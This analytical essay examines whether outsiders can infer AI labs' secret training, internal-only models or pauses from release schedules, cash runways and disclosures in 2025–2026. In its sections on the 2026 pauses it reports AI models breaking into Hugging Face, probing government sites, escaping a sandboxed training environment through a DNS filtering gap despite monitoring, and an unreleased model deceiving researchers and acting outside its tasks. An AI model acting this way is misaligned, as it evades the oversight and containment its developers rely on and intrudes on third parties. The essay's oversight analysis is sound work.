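| Revenue lost each month | Months of cash, steady costs | Months of cash, higher costs | Months of cash, full commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 53 | 36 | 24 |
| 10% | 45 | 31 | 22 |
| 24% | 39 | 28 | 20 |
| All of it at once | 36 | 25 | 19 |

Anthropic could pay its bills for a year and a half even if every customer left on the first day and all the commitments fell due as assumed. After six months without a new model, the length of the silence in the earlier example, it would still have more than $175 billion, with revenue falling by 24% a month and costs at the higher level.

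Costs affect the runway more than customer losses do. If all the customers leave at once instead of leaving at 5% a month, the runway shortens by between 5 and 17 months. Moving from steady costs to full commitments shortens it by between 17 and 29 months. An observer estimating how long Anthropic could stay quiet should therefore consider when its computing bills fall due at least as carefully as how loyal its customers are.

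Several of the simplifications make the estimated runway too short. Anthropic earned $1.1 billion in interest in the first half of the year, and a company that lost customers could rent out some of the chips it had used to serve them. Other simplifications make the estimate too long, because staff who hold shares might leave if the share price fell, and suppliers might ask for earlier payment.

One round of fundraising can quickly change whether an AI company must keep releasing models. Within a few months, OpenAI went from badly needing its customers to being able to do without them for some time. At the end of 2025 it had just over $50 billion in assets, nearly half of it cash, according to 赵. With no sales, that cash would have lasted about nine months at its 2025 rate of spending. OpenAI then raised $122 billion, which would extend that to more than four years if it all arrived in cash.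 But if OpenAI spends its promised $600 billion evenly from 2026 to 2030, the money would last only about 15 months from January 2026, not counting wages.

In the earlier example, outside funding raised a covert developer's chance of silence from 0.2 to 0.8. Since its share offering, Anthropic has had enough money to behave like the funded developer. But 0.8 may be too high, because a company that can afford silence may still be unwilling to let a $68-billion-a-year business shrink by a quarter every month.

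Shareholders would usually object if a company stopped releasing models, but at Anthropic they could do little except sell. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the seven founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake generally elects a majority of the board. The company is also legally required to balance its stockholders' financial interests against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. This arrangement would help its managers resist pressure to release a dangerous model, but it would equally help them keep a secret project going while sales fell. An outsider could not tell from the company's silence which was happening.

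### Developers that do not need customers

Safe Superintelligence is the clearest exception to the claim that an AI company must sell something. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it with two colleagues in 2024 and announced that it would sell nothing before its first product, a safe superintelligence. Investors had nevertheless put in about $3 billion by spring 2025. They knew there would be no releases before then, so neither they nor anyone else could infer from one or even three years of silence that the company had stopped work. In this respect it resembles a state programme, although it depends on investors, who can lose patience.

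Its budget makes it a limited exception. At Anthropic's third-quarter rate of spending, $3 billion would last about two weeks. A lab without a product can do important research with that much money, and a better method might make up for a smaller budget. But if progress continues to depend on very large amounts of computing power, a lab that wants to keep up with the leaders will need more money than investors have so far given a company without a product. Anthropic and OpenAI raised their much larger sums after showing that people would pay for their models.

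Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory belong to companies that already make money from other businesses. Alphabet, which owns Google, made a net profit of about $100 billion in 2024, almost three times what OpenAI spent in 2025. Meta made about $62 billion, nearly all of it from advertising. Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* calls the AI efforts of Google, Meta and SpaceX "profit-insensitive". Runway calculations like the one above don't apply to such labs, because their parent companies could fund them indefinitely.

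These groups still have reasons to release models. Google has to defend its search business against chatbots, and Axios reported that investors warmed to Alphabet when Gemini pulled ahead. But a group can profit from a model without offering it to anyone, such as by using it to choose which ads people see. Google even earns money when a competitor's model sells. According to Nolan, nearly half of Anthropic's revenue passes through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which keep a share. If Google DeepMind stopped releasing models, outsiders could infer very little from the lost revenue about whether it had stopped building them.

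DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose R1 model alarmed stock markets in January 2025, is an exception of a different kind. It grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that paid for its research, and anyone can download its models for free. It didn't need income from these releases, and perhaps made them for prestige, to attract researchers or because its founder believes in open research. So a steady release cadence doesn't prove that a developer needs money. If DeepSeek stopped releasing models, an observer would have to ask whether its motives had changed, and motives are much harder to estimate from outside than a cash balance. High-Flyer could also keep a model that is better than everyone else's for its own trading.

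### Whether the best models are worth more in use than on sale

A company that does need revenue might one day earn more by keeping its best model than by selling access to it. Big Technology argues that this depends on the size of the lab's lead. A lab far ahead of everyone else should sell its model at a high price. If several labs are level, models become cheap, and profits go to whoever builds the best products on top of them. Big Technology describes OpenAI and Anthropic as having a narrow lead. If a lab in that position sells access to its best model, competitors can use it to build rival products, whereas keeping the model lets the lab build and sell things that nobody else can.

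AI companies have already begun, in a small way, to sell finished products built on their models. Anthropic sells Claude Code, a programming tool, and Claude Design, while OpenAI has put its own coding tool into ChatGPT. Customers can see how good these products are, so a lab that sold only finished products would still reveal something about its best model, though less than if outsiders could test the model directly.

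*How the AI Labs Make Profit (Maybe, Eventually)*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further, suggesting that labs could run whole businesses of their own. Its main example is trading. A trader's edge, such as reading company reports faster, is worth less in total when two firms have it than when only one does, because competition between them reduces the profit. An AI lab that sells its best model to every trading firm therefore destroys most of the model's value for trading, all of which it could keep by trading for itself. The essay adds drug discovery as another possibility and points to Anthropic's purchase of a biotechnology company, Coefficient Bio. It also mentions an unsourced rumour that Safe Superintelligence trades on its own account.

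If labs paid for their research with trading profits, the argument that they must release models to earn revenue would fail, even for companies that need every dollar. A lab could release nothing, and its silence would be a sign of success. Labs can also use their models to speed up their own AI research, which earns nothing directly but could be worth more than trading or selling models.

The main objection to keeping the best models back is financial. Big Technology concedes that doing so would probably wreck a lab's API revenue just when the lab wanted to impress stock market investors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, rejected the idea in an interview. He said of the technology, "I want to put that in everyone's hands," and called concentrated power over AI terrifying.

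The figures support the objection, at least for now. Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue is $68 billion. If 80% of that still comes from customers who pay by usage, about $54 billion a year is at stake. The essay estimates that all trading firms together earn about $200 billion a year from trading, so Anthropic would have to capture more than a quarter of the industry's income to replace what it stood to lose. It would be competing with firms that have decades of experience, and a newcomer that large would shrink the opportunities it was trying to exploit. New drugs would take even longer to bring in revenue because they must first go through years of clinical trials.

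But a lab can keep its best model for trading or product development and go on selling its second best, as long as the second best is good enough. It then loses only the extra revenue the better model would have brought in. Labs already accept that loss for months at a time. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, and Cloutier and colleagues estimate a gap of about 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable. OpenAI and Anthropic had older models to sell in the meantime.

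### Which companies have to release, and when

A company that depends on sales has to offer something about as good as the best model its rivals sell. Having a better model in reserve does not affect its customers' choices, because they cannot compare a product with a model they have never seen. A lab six months ahead of its rivals could sell a model six months behind its best and lose very little business, while a lab with no lead could not hold back much for long. The claim that companies must sell their best model is therefore true only of those without a lead, and rivals would worry most about hidden work at a lab that is ahead.

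| Developer | Must it sell something? | Must it sell its best model? | Must it release new models often? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Anthropic | Yes, over several years | Only when it has no lead | Only while rivals do |
| Google DeepMind, Meta | No, other businesses can pay | No | No, though rivals may take users |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not while investors are patient | No | No |
| DeepSeek | Not while its owner pays | No | No |

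The need for revenue limits how long OpenAI and Anthropic could go without selling anything, so a very long silence from either would be hard to explain as covert work. On the figures above, Anthropic's limit is between one and a half and four and a half years.

Much of the pressure to release often comes from competitors, and an agreement to pause would remove much of it. If all the leading companies promised to stop training new models but kept selling their existing ones, customers would have no better option to switch to, so revenue would hold up without new releases. A company that secretly broke the promise could pay for the hidden training from sales rather than savings. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's sales covered almost all its costs, including research. Developers outside the agreement, such as those releasing open models, would bring some of the pressure back within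 months, but they would also give the companies inside it a reason to abandon it. Commercial need is therefore a weaker check on secret work during a joint pause than when companies are racing each other.

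## Models that companies use but do not sell

A company that has to keep selling models can still keep its best one for internal use. The argument from revenue therefore also depends on the premise that a company's products reveal what it can build. In this section, restraint means not training models beyond an agreed level of capability. Selling a model above that level would show that the company had broken a promise to stop there, but if all its products are below the level, a rival still needs to know how much more capable its internal models are.

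This difference is the internal-public gap. It can be a gap in time, such as the months between a model's first use by staff and its release, or in capability, between the best model staff use and the best one customers can buy. Some internal systems never go on sale. For example, Google's engineers have a coding assistant, Gemini for Google, which AI Frontiers describes as internal-only and trained on proprietary data.

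### How long models stay inside the company

Companies rarely publish the date on which their staff began using a model, so outsiders have to rely on other dates. Buck and Anders give the dates for GPT-4 and o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company*. The blogger miclchen collected the dates on which outside testers got access in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for the research and checking some entries by hand. Only the last row of the table starts from a date of first internal use published by the company.

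| Model | Earliest public trace | Release | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pre-training, August 2022 | March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | Project known as Q*, November 2023 | September 2024 | About 10 months |
| GPT-4o | Outside testers, early March 2024 | 13 May 2024 | About 10 weeks |
| GPT-5 | Outside testers, 10 July 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 28 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Outside testers, 22 September 2025 | 29 September 2025 | 7 days |
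| Claude Opus 4.5 | Outside testers, 13 November 2025 | 24 November 2025 | 11 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Outside testers, 24 January 2026 | 5 February 2026 | 12 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff use, 24 February 2026 | Model of the same class, 9 June 2026 | 105 days |

The dates when testers got access give only a minimum for how long a company had a model before release, and the actual time can be much longer. METR got access to an early version of o1 nine days before its launch, when the project was about ten months old, but those ten months probably include research on the method before there was a finished model to use. GPT-4's seven months include the further training and testing that followed pre-training. Averaging these figures would be a mistake, and the short gaps of 2025 do not prove that companies had stopped holding models back.

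The gap may have shrunk for a time. Buck and Anders argue that competition now pushes companies to release models soon after training and testing them, and that it probably prevents OpenAI from keeping a leading model to itself for seven months any more. They estimate that a safety researcher who joined a leading lab would learn about as much as they would by seeing 2.5 months into the future. That figure covers all useful private information, including how companies train their models to behave, so it isn't a direct estimate of the gap between models.

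*Model access for third-parties*, a mid-2026 essay, guesses that public models will lag the best internal ones by three to six months. It predicts that the lag will grow because models need more vetting and governments are now involved in release decisions. The record of Mythos Preview supports the longer end of that range, but it is only one model, and an unusual one.

### Claude Mythos Preview

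Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. Nineteen days later, its staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, a considerably better model. In the Mythos Preview system card, which reports the model's test results and risks, Anthropic said that for the first time it had held a 24-hour review before allowing widespread internal use. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage the company's own systems.

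Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after internal use began. *The Deferral Trap*, an essay on AI governance, notes that it was unusual to publish a 244-page system card for a model with no planned public release. Mythos Preview could find and exploit zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about, in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave a small number of partners access for cyber defence through Project Glasswing. It stated in a footnote to the card that its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks, did not require it to withhold the model. Mowshowitz noted in *Claude Mythos* that no model since GPT-2 had started out closed to all public use.

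The capability gap was large enough to matter for Anthropic's own research. In March, when only insiders had the model, the company asked 130 members of its research teams to compare their output using it with what they would produce without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Self-reports of this kind tend to be too high, and Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

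A test with a fixed goal supports the same conclusion. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and then Opus 4.8 while only staff and partners could use Mythos Preview, which did much better than Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking ability. An observer who counted releases would have correctly concluded that Anthropic was regularly shipping better models, but would have missed its best one. Outsiders knew of Mythos Preview because Anthropic chose to describe it. Rivals would not have learned the same detail through laws on reporting internal use.

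On 9 June Anthropic offered the public a model of the same class. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the launch describes two versions with identical weights. Mythos 5 went to trusted partners, while Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with extra safeguards. When the safeguards detect certain subjects, including cybersecurity and biology, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Fortune's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos model to the public* (2026) reported early data in which Fable gave all the answers in at least 95% of its sessions.

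But the safeguards make it harder for outsiders to measure what Anthropic has. A customer who tests Fable 5 on hacking gets results similar to those of Opus 4.8, even though the underlying model is far better. Fable also hands over requests about building leading AI models, such as the design of pre-training systems. Rivals would like to measure this skill to learn whether Anthropic's models are speeding up its research. The two versions differ in capability even though they came out on the same day.

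A few outside testers have more access than the public, but how much varies. METR tested Mythos 5, and its results agreed with Anthropic's view that the model was still well below the company's engineers at AI research. According to a comment under *Model access for third-parties*, Apollo Research could not use Fable without the restrictions on AI research.

Fable 5 had been publicly available for only three days when, on 12 June, the American government barred foreign nationals from using it and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could not check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone until 1 July. According to DW, the order covered foreign nationals on Anthropic's staff, and officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that both companies objected to this case-by-case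 approach. For almost three weeks, the best Claude model on sale was weaker than the best one in early June, although Anthropic's ability to build models had not declined.

### Proofs from models nobody could buy

Outsiders can also learn about unreleased models from mathematical proofs. Anyone with the right training or software can check a proof without access to the model that found it, so a difficult new proof can show that a lab has a very capable model even if the lab never sells it.

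OpenAI's 2025 math olympiad model was an early example. The company kept it internal when it released GPT-5 that August. In November, DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, a free model that also reached gold-medal standard on the competition's problems when given plenty of computing time. By then, a good olympiad result no longer showed that a lab was ahead of what was publicly available.

The gap was more striking in September 2026. On 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its president called a "generational leap" (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Five days later, the company revealed that a more powerful, unreleased model had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). The proof shows that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite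 speeds under a smooth outside force.

*Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, 2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had worked on the proof for 88 hours. The agents must have started by about 4 September, even if OpenAI announced the result as soon as they finished. The stronger model was therefore in use within a day or so of Astra's launch, and probably before it. OpenAI (2026) had introduced Astra as the most capable model it had ever "broadly deployed", careful wording that did not rule out a more capable model inside the company.

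Computing power may explain some of the difference. Ten thousand agents ran for 88 hours, or about 100 years of combined running time, which few customers could buy even if the model were on sale. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also disputes credit for the method, saying that OpenAI took it up after hearing of unpublished work by him and a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work. A correct proof establishes the theorem, but outsiders still depend on the company's account of how much the model did alone.

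They got a broader sample a month later, on 6 October, when OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day over a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Mowshowitz reported in *New Math from OpenAI* that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, which makes long human guidance an unlikely explanation for the results. The success rate of about 9% is also more informative than one spectacular proof would be.

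OpenAI's next Astra model to reach customers, GPT-6.2, came out in November. If it matches the unreleased models at mathematics, the public waited for a comparable model for at least seven weeks after the Navier–Stokes announcement and more than three weeks after the manuscripts. If it doesn't, OpenAI still hasn't released a comparable model.

OpenAI chose to make all of these results public. A lab that preferred to keep quiet could leave its proofs unpublished. Mathematics also tests only part of what a model can do, and a model that is brilliant at mathematics may not be equally good at AI research.

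### Computing power that leaves no trace in products

Labs divide their chips between serving customers and research, which includes experiments, training runs and running the models that staff use for their own work. Customers notice when too few chips are serving them, because the service slows down or the lab limits their use, but they can't see how large the research share is.

OpenAI's 2025 accounts allow a rough estimate of how it divided computing power between research and serving customers. The company spent $34 billion, of which $19.2 billion (56%) went to research and development, including salaries and other non-computing costs. The other $14.8 billion covered marketing and administration as well as serving customers. Assuming that three-quarters of the research budget, or $14.4 billion, went on computing, research had 49% of the computing power if serving customers took all of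 the other spending, and 66% if it took half. If only half of the research budget went on computing, those shares fall to 39% and 56%. Research probably had between two-fifths and two-thirds of OpenAI's computing power, measured by cost.

An outsider could try to estimate how much computing power a lab uses for research by subtracting what its customers seem to use from its total. But if serving customers cost about $14.8 billion and the outsider's estimate of that was off by 20%, the research estimate would be off by about $3 billion, enough for three leading pre-training runs at the 2025 price of about $1 billion each. A rival could therefore have quite good information about a lab's sales and data centres and still not know whether the lab had trained another model.

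### Whether a lab could speed up in secret

The gap would matter most if AI systems took over AI research. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay, considers a company whose models become good enough to improve their successors, so that capabilities grow extremely fast for a few months. The company uses its best models for research and goes on selling weaker ones. The public sees the usual launches and learns what happened only afterwards. The essay describes this as "somewhat unlikely, but plausible and concerning". Its argument depends on the company wanting secrecy, being able to pay for it and being able to keep its staff quiet.

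There is a fairly strong case that companies have a motive to keep some models private. A company that revealed sudden progress might provoke competitors into racing harder. Its government might slow it down, or take over the project to gain a military advantage, and foreign spies would have more reason to steal the model. AI Frontiers adds that a lab gains little commercially by selling rivals a tool that would help them catch up.

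So far, the leading labs have advertised their use of AI in research. Anthropic published its staff poll, along with the finding that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes Anthropic's decision to put its signs of self-improvement in writing as significant, and says it also benefits the company's brand as the responsible lab. In September OpenAI announced that it had built an "automated research intern". These companies evidently saw more to gain from talking than from silence, at least while the speed-up was modest. They might stay silent if it became large enough to give one of them a decisive lead.

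Even when a developer is open about its general direction, outsiders can't check its pace. Mythos Preview improved on earlier models by more than the previous trend predicted, as an observer might expect if AI had begun to accelerate research. After interviewing the people involved, Anthropic attributed the improvement to human researchers. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes the company's admission that this was its most direct evidence but also the part it was "least able to substantiate publicly", because the details were sensitive. The explanation may well be correct, but a rival would have to take Anthropic's word for it.

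Events have favoured the essay's argument about funding. It guessed that an intelligence explosion would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, within a much wider range of possibilities, and took seriously the objection that investors like to see users and revenue. The largest share offering it could cite had raised about $30 billion. Anthropic has an estimated $212 billion in cash, about twice the top of the essay's central range, and could also keep selling its second-best models. A listed company publishes regular accounts, but a large total for research spending doesn't show shareholders what the research has produced.

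The essay's premise that fewer people need to know about a project when AI systems do most of the work is weaker for now. At Anthropic, people still choose the research problems and judge the results. In one experiment the company described, Claude agents outperformed two human researchers on an AI safety problem, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules. As long as people have these roles, a large acceleration would involve many people who could talk about it. Buck and Anders report that rumours already travel between labs, and that an ordinary technical employee learns more than half of what the chief executive knows and a well-connected outsider does not.

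It is less clear that a leak would convince anyone. Axios reported that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 and wrote publicly that Anthropic and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He was in a position to know, but his warning contained nothing an outsider could test. The essay anticipates such doubts, because people have heard many exaggerated claims about AI, and a reader replied that a whistleblower would need proof, such as records of the model's research. Sincere insiders can also be wrong. In the first weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use, some Anthropic staff credited it with major independent contributions to research, but these claims did not hold up on closer inspection.

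Data centres are the hardest part of such a project to hide, because satellites can photograph them. But companies are already building enormous ones for ordinary business, so new construction alone would reveal little. According to the essay, most of the construction would also probably be finished before the acceleration began. Foreign intelligence agencies might find out by other means, and a rival government would then know more than the public.

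Competition is the remaining objection, since a company selling weak models would lose customers. Epoch AI, a research group, found that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. However, it compared only models that companies have made available, so the finding can't show how far open models trail a lab's best internal one. Competition pushes a company to sell strong models without limiting how much stronger its internal ones can be. Buck and Anders expect the pressure to release to ease if one company pulls clearly ahead, which is when outsiders would most want to know what models it had.

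A company's secret advantage could grow even if the delay between internal use and release stayed the same. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with figures from an AI Futures forecasting model. They show how many times faster software research would go with the newest internal model and with older ones.

| Forecast date | Newest internal model | Model three months older | Model six months older |
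|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | 2.8 times | About 2 times | About 1.5 times |
| February 2029 | 84 times | 9 times | 3.3 times |
| May 2029 | 1,700 times | 84 times | 9 times |

With a constant three-month delay, the insiders' advantage over customers rises from a factor of about 1.4 in June 2028 to about 20 in May 2029. These numbers come from a forecast in which AI progress accelerates sharply, and according to the essay, they probably overstate the disadvantage for outsiders who work on things other than software. Whatever the exact figures, more progress happens in a fixed number of months when progress speeds up, so the gap can widen even if the release cadence stays steady.

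A release therefore gives only a lower bound on what a company can build, and regular releases raise that bound without setting an upper one. On 6 April 2026, Anthropic's products showed that it could build at least Opus 4.6, but its staff had been using Mythos Preview for six weeks. The launch of Fable 5 in June gave customers a rough idea of what those staff had been using since February. If a company never sells its best model, its customers don't get even a late indication of what it can do.

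## What outsiders could see of the pauses and delays of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic each paused some of their training in 2026 and later told the public. Because these pauses are known, we can use them to test whether someone who watched only the companies' launches would have noticed. Several models also came late or did not appear when expected in 2025 and 2026 while training continued, and an observer could have mistaken those gaps for pauses. Restraint here means choosing not to train, in the case of the training pauses, or choosing not to release, in the case of finished models that a company held back.

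### OpenAI's halt after the Hugging Face break-in

After its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running its leading models on any research job that could execute code or reach the internet. It soon restored a more restricted way of running code, then went through the remaining jobs one by one. It also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release for two weeks. OpenAI disclosed all this on 18 August but did not give the dates of the two-week pause. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, placed its start in July.

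Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold but continued smaller runs, other research and work on products for customers. Forlini also reported that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

Outsiders had some warning, but none from the release record. In the first week of August, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that the company had slowed its testing while it improved security, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

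The two-week halt was apparently over by the time the public heard of it, since OpenAI described it in the past tense. Some coverage made this unclear. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* reported that day that the company "is pausing some model work", and two weeks later Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* described OpenAI as having committed to a two-week pause, which sounds like a promise of a future pause.

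The largest run was still on hold on 18 August. OpenAI restarted it on 28 August and disclosed the restart on 1 September, in its announcement about Astra's hacking abilities. Some smaller experimental runs remained on hold.

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, 16 days after OpenAI disclosed the halt. Anyone counting launches would have thought the company was working at full speed. OpenAI said it had delayed parts of Astra's development and release, but in early August it had described Astra only as an upcoming model, so outsiders had no date from which to measure the delay.

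### Anthropic's halt

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would not need to pause work on its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios concluded that the two companies were publicly diverging and that their release schedules might too.

Around 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training because of incidents, made public in July, in which Claude models had reached real computer systems during security tests. In one case, an outside tester had misconfigured the test environment, leaving it connected to the internet. According to 杨, Anthropic found three such incidents among more than 141,000 test runs, and two of the affected companies had not noticed until Anthropic told them.

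For several weeks, Anthropic stopped reinforcement learning on unreleased models in its higher-risk environments, the simulated settings in which a model attempts its tasks. It also stopped outside tests of those models' hacking abilities and briefly stopped its own tests. Axios reported that most of the reinforcement learning had resumed by the time of the announcement, though some environments were still paused pending a manual review or better monitoring.

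Anthropic paused some training several weeks before 1 September and had resumed most of the work by that date, so it had very probably stopped before OpenAI announced its own halt. Anthropic may still have been in its pause on 14 August, when it argued that no pause was required. Those positions are compatible, because switching off the riskiest environments is a much smaller step than stopping work on a model. But observers had taken Anthropic's silence about a pause to mean that there wasn't one. Outsiders can't tell which company paused first, because neither published a start date.

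Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, and product teams had stopped developing new features. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) dates the first of these transfers to April. Anthropic still released Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 between April and June, and several models in the third quarter, when it halted training in some environments. Outsiders therefore could not have inferred either change from its release cadence, though one might expect the transfers to slow launches more than the training halt would.

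### OpenAI's second halt

On 20 September an OpenAI research model was trying to answer a question in a training environment that was supposed to have no internet access. It found a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that looks up the numerical addresses of websites, and used it to contact an outside chatbot. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), monitoring software raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. A month earlier, OpenAI had told staff to pause any activity if they couldn't dismiss an alert as a false alarm within 30 minutes.

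The company then stopped training and testing its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. This was broader than the August halt because it also restricted what staff could do with finished models. OpenAI abandoned the training run in which the escape happened and planned a new one.

杨 reported that ChatGPT and the API worked as usual, so customers would have noticed nothing. OpenAI also launched two new models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, the same week it announced the halt. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) cited these launches as evidence of the company's "breakneck speed".

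The public learned of OpenAI's training halt on Friday 25 September, a few hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites. Condon wrote that OpenAI decided to stop after that disclosure, but OpenAI later said the halt began on 20 September. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reported that training and internal use of the strongest models resumed on 1 October. OpenAI did not announce the resumption until 23 October, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*.

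Someone who relied on the announcements would have believed that OpenAI's training halt lasted 28 days, from 25 September to 23 October. It actually lasted 11 days, and OpenAI was training its models again for 22 of the 28 days. A rival that had stopped in sympathy and waited for news would have stayed stopped for three weeks after OpenAI resumed.

Outsiders had few clues in the meantime. On 6 October OpenAI posted its 722 mathematics manuscripts, which showed that it had a strong unreleased model. But the model could have written them before the halt, so they were not evidence that training had restarted.

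One piece of evidence about the halt came from outside OpenAI. During the halt, the company had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Brotli then published a record of the flaw and released fixed versions. Outsiders can thus confirm that OpenAI's agents found a real weakness. This makes it more believable that the company used the time for security work, but it doesn't confirm that training had stopped.

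### Whether anyone could have inferred the halts

The waiting-time calculation used earlier for a silent company also works for these shorter periods. Suppose a company releases models at random times, on average every 51 days, the most recent average that Cloutier and colleagues found for OpenAI and Anthropic. If nothing has changed, there is an 81% chance of no release in any given 11 days and a 76% chance of none in 14. A halt that made releases impossible would therefore make 11 days of silence only about 1.2 times as likely as usual, and 14 days about 1.3 times.

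OpenAI launched Sol and Luna in September, so outsiders saw no silence that month. An observer who treated new models as a sign of normal work would have become more confident that OpenAI was training as usual. That inference would have been wrong because companies launch models that they finished training earlier.

A halt could still show up as a late launch. If the September halt delayed OpenAI's next model by the full 11 days, an observer would have to distinguish that delay from ordinary variation. In the random model, the standard deviation of the gaps equals their average, 51 days, which is almost five times the delay. An observer would need to average about 86 delayed gaps to be reasonably sure that they were 11 days longer than normal, and the halt could have produced only one. A delay would be easier to detect at a company that keeps to a regular schedule, but the observer would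 have to know the schedule.

Anthropic's six-week postponement of pre-training is still under way in early December. Anthropic announced it near the start, so outsiders didn't have to infer it from launches. Any effect on the release record will come in 2027.

These pauses are all short, and the companies chose to disclose them. If a company stopped for a month and told nobody, the case would be missing from this comparison. A year without training would be easier to notice, because the company would eventually run out of finished models to launch.

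### A model that OpenAI decided not to release

Three days after OpenAI announced its September halt, The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and OpenAI then confirmed it. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar reported that in internal tests the model had disregarded instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

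Beaumont presented the decision as the latest step in OpenAI's effort to slow down, alongside the training halt. These two acts of restraint had different causes. OpenAI halted training after a model escaped its training environment, and it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because of how that model performed in safety tests before a planned launch.

Press accounts also disagreed about whether OpenAI had delayed the model or cancelled it, and both descriptions turned out to be partly right. OpenAI did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, but customers got a better version, GPT-6.2 Astra, a few weeks later in November.

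Without the Journal's report, few people outside OpenAI would have noticed that the model was missing. GPT-6.2 Astra launched in November, at most ten weeks after Sol and Luna launched in late September. With releases averaging 51 days apart, about a quarter of all gaps are longer than ten weeks. The only lasting trace in the release record is the jump in version number from 6 to 6.2, and software companies skip numbers for many reasons.

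A similar case in 2025 was easier to see because OpenAI had promised an open-weight model in advance. The Hans India's *Sam Altman Confirms Indefinite Delay of OpenAI’s Open-Source Model Over Safety* reported that Altman first moved the launch to a week in July and then postponed it without a new date. He said OpenAI needed time for more safety tests because it could not take the weights back after publishing them.

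The "indefinite" delay lasted less than a month. OpenAI published the model as gpt-oss on 5 August 2025 and launched GPT-5 two days later. Outsiders would have been wrong to read the delay as a sign that OpenAI was slowing down in general.

### Models that went missing for other reasons

The most visible gap of 2026 began on 12 June, when Anthropic withdrew Claude Fable 5 three days after its launch. Customers were already using the model, so they knew at once that it was gone. Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of the American government's order barring foreign users. The government lifted its controls on Mythos 5 on 26 June and on Fable 5 on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

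Anthropic objected to the order and put the model back on sale as soon as the government allowed, so the removal was not restraint in the sense used here, which requires a choice by the developer. A few commentators nonetheless suggested that the company had got the caution it wanted. The removal also did not show that Anthropic had stopped developing models. If the government had acted in secret and Anthropic had announced the withdrawal without explanation, outsiders might well have concluded that the company had found something alarming in its own model.

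DeepSeek's missing R2 was harder to interpret. Soon after R1 came out in January 2025, press reports suggested that a successor would follow by May, but it did not appear. DeepSeek said little, so observers had to choose between several explanations, including a shortage of American chips and a model that wasn't good enough.

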